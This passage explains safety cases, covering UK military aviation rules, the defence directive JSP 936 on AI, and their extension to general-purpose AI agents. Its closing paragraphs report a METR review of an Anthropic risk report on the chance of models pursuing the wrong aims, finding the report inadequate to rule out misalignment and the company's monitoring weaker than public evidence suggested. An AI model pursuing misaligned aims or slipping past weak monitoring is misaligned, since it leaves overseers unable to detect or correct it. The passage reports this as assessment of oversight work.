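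Military aviation has the most developed arrangements. The manual on air system safety cases, which the ministry rewrote in light of the Nimrod accident, also covers aircraft without a pilot on board. A senior officer, the operating duty holder, owns the case for aircraft in service. The Military Aviation Authority sets the rules and checks that people follow them. It is separate from the units that fly the aircraft but belongs to the same ministry, so it is less independent than an outside regulator would be.

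JSP 815, the ministry's general safety policy, also covers autonomous equipment. Another directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), adds requirements for AI. For example, each part of the organisation must have senior officers who are responsible for the proper use of AI. People remain accountable for what an AI system does. A system that complies with JSP 936 still needs a safety case, because a truck whose AI has passed an ethical review could still have inadequate brakes.

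The ministry does not normally publish these safety cases, partly because they describe the limits of military equipment. Outsiders can read the rules but have little way to check how well anyone applied them.

### General-purpose AI agents

Researchers have applied the same form to general-purpose AI agents, AI models that carry out many kinds of task on a computer with little supervision. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) and the templates by Lee, Zhu and colleagues both take their definition of a safety case from the defence standard. *The BIG Argument* covers everything from narrow components to general-purpose models, and requires the argument to address the whole system in its context of use.

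The words "given application" and "given environment" are much harder to apply to such an agent than to the van, because one agent might edit a spreadsheet, write software and answer a medical question on the same day. A developer can make the argument manageable by limiting it to particular uses or kinds of harm.

In October 2026 METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

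METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report. These led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
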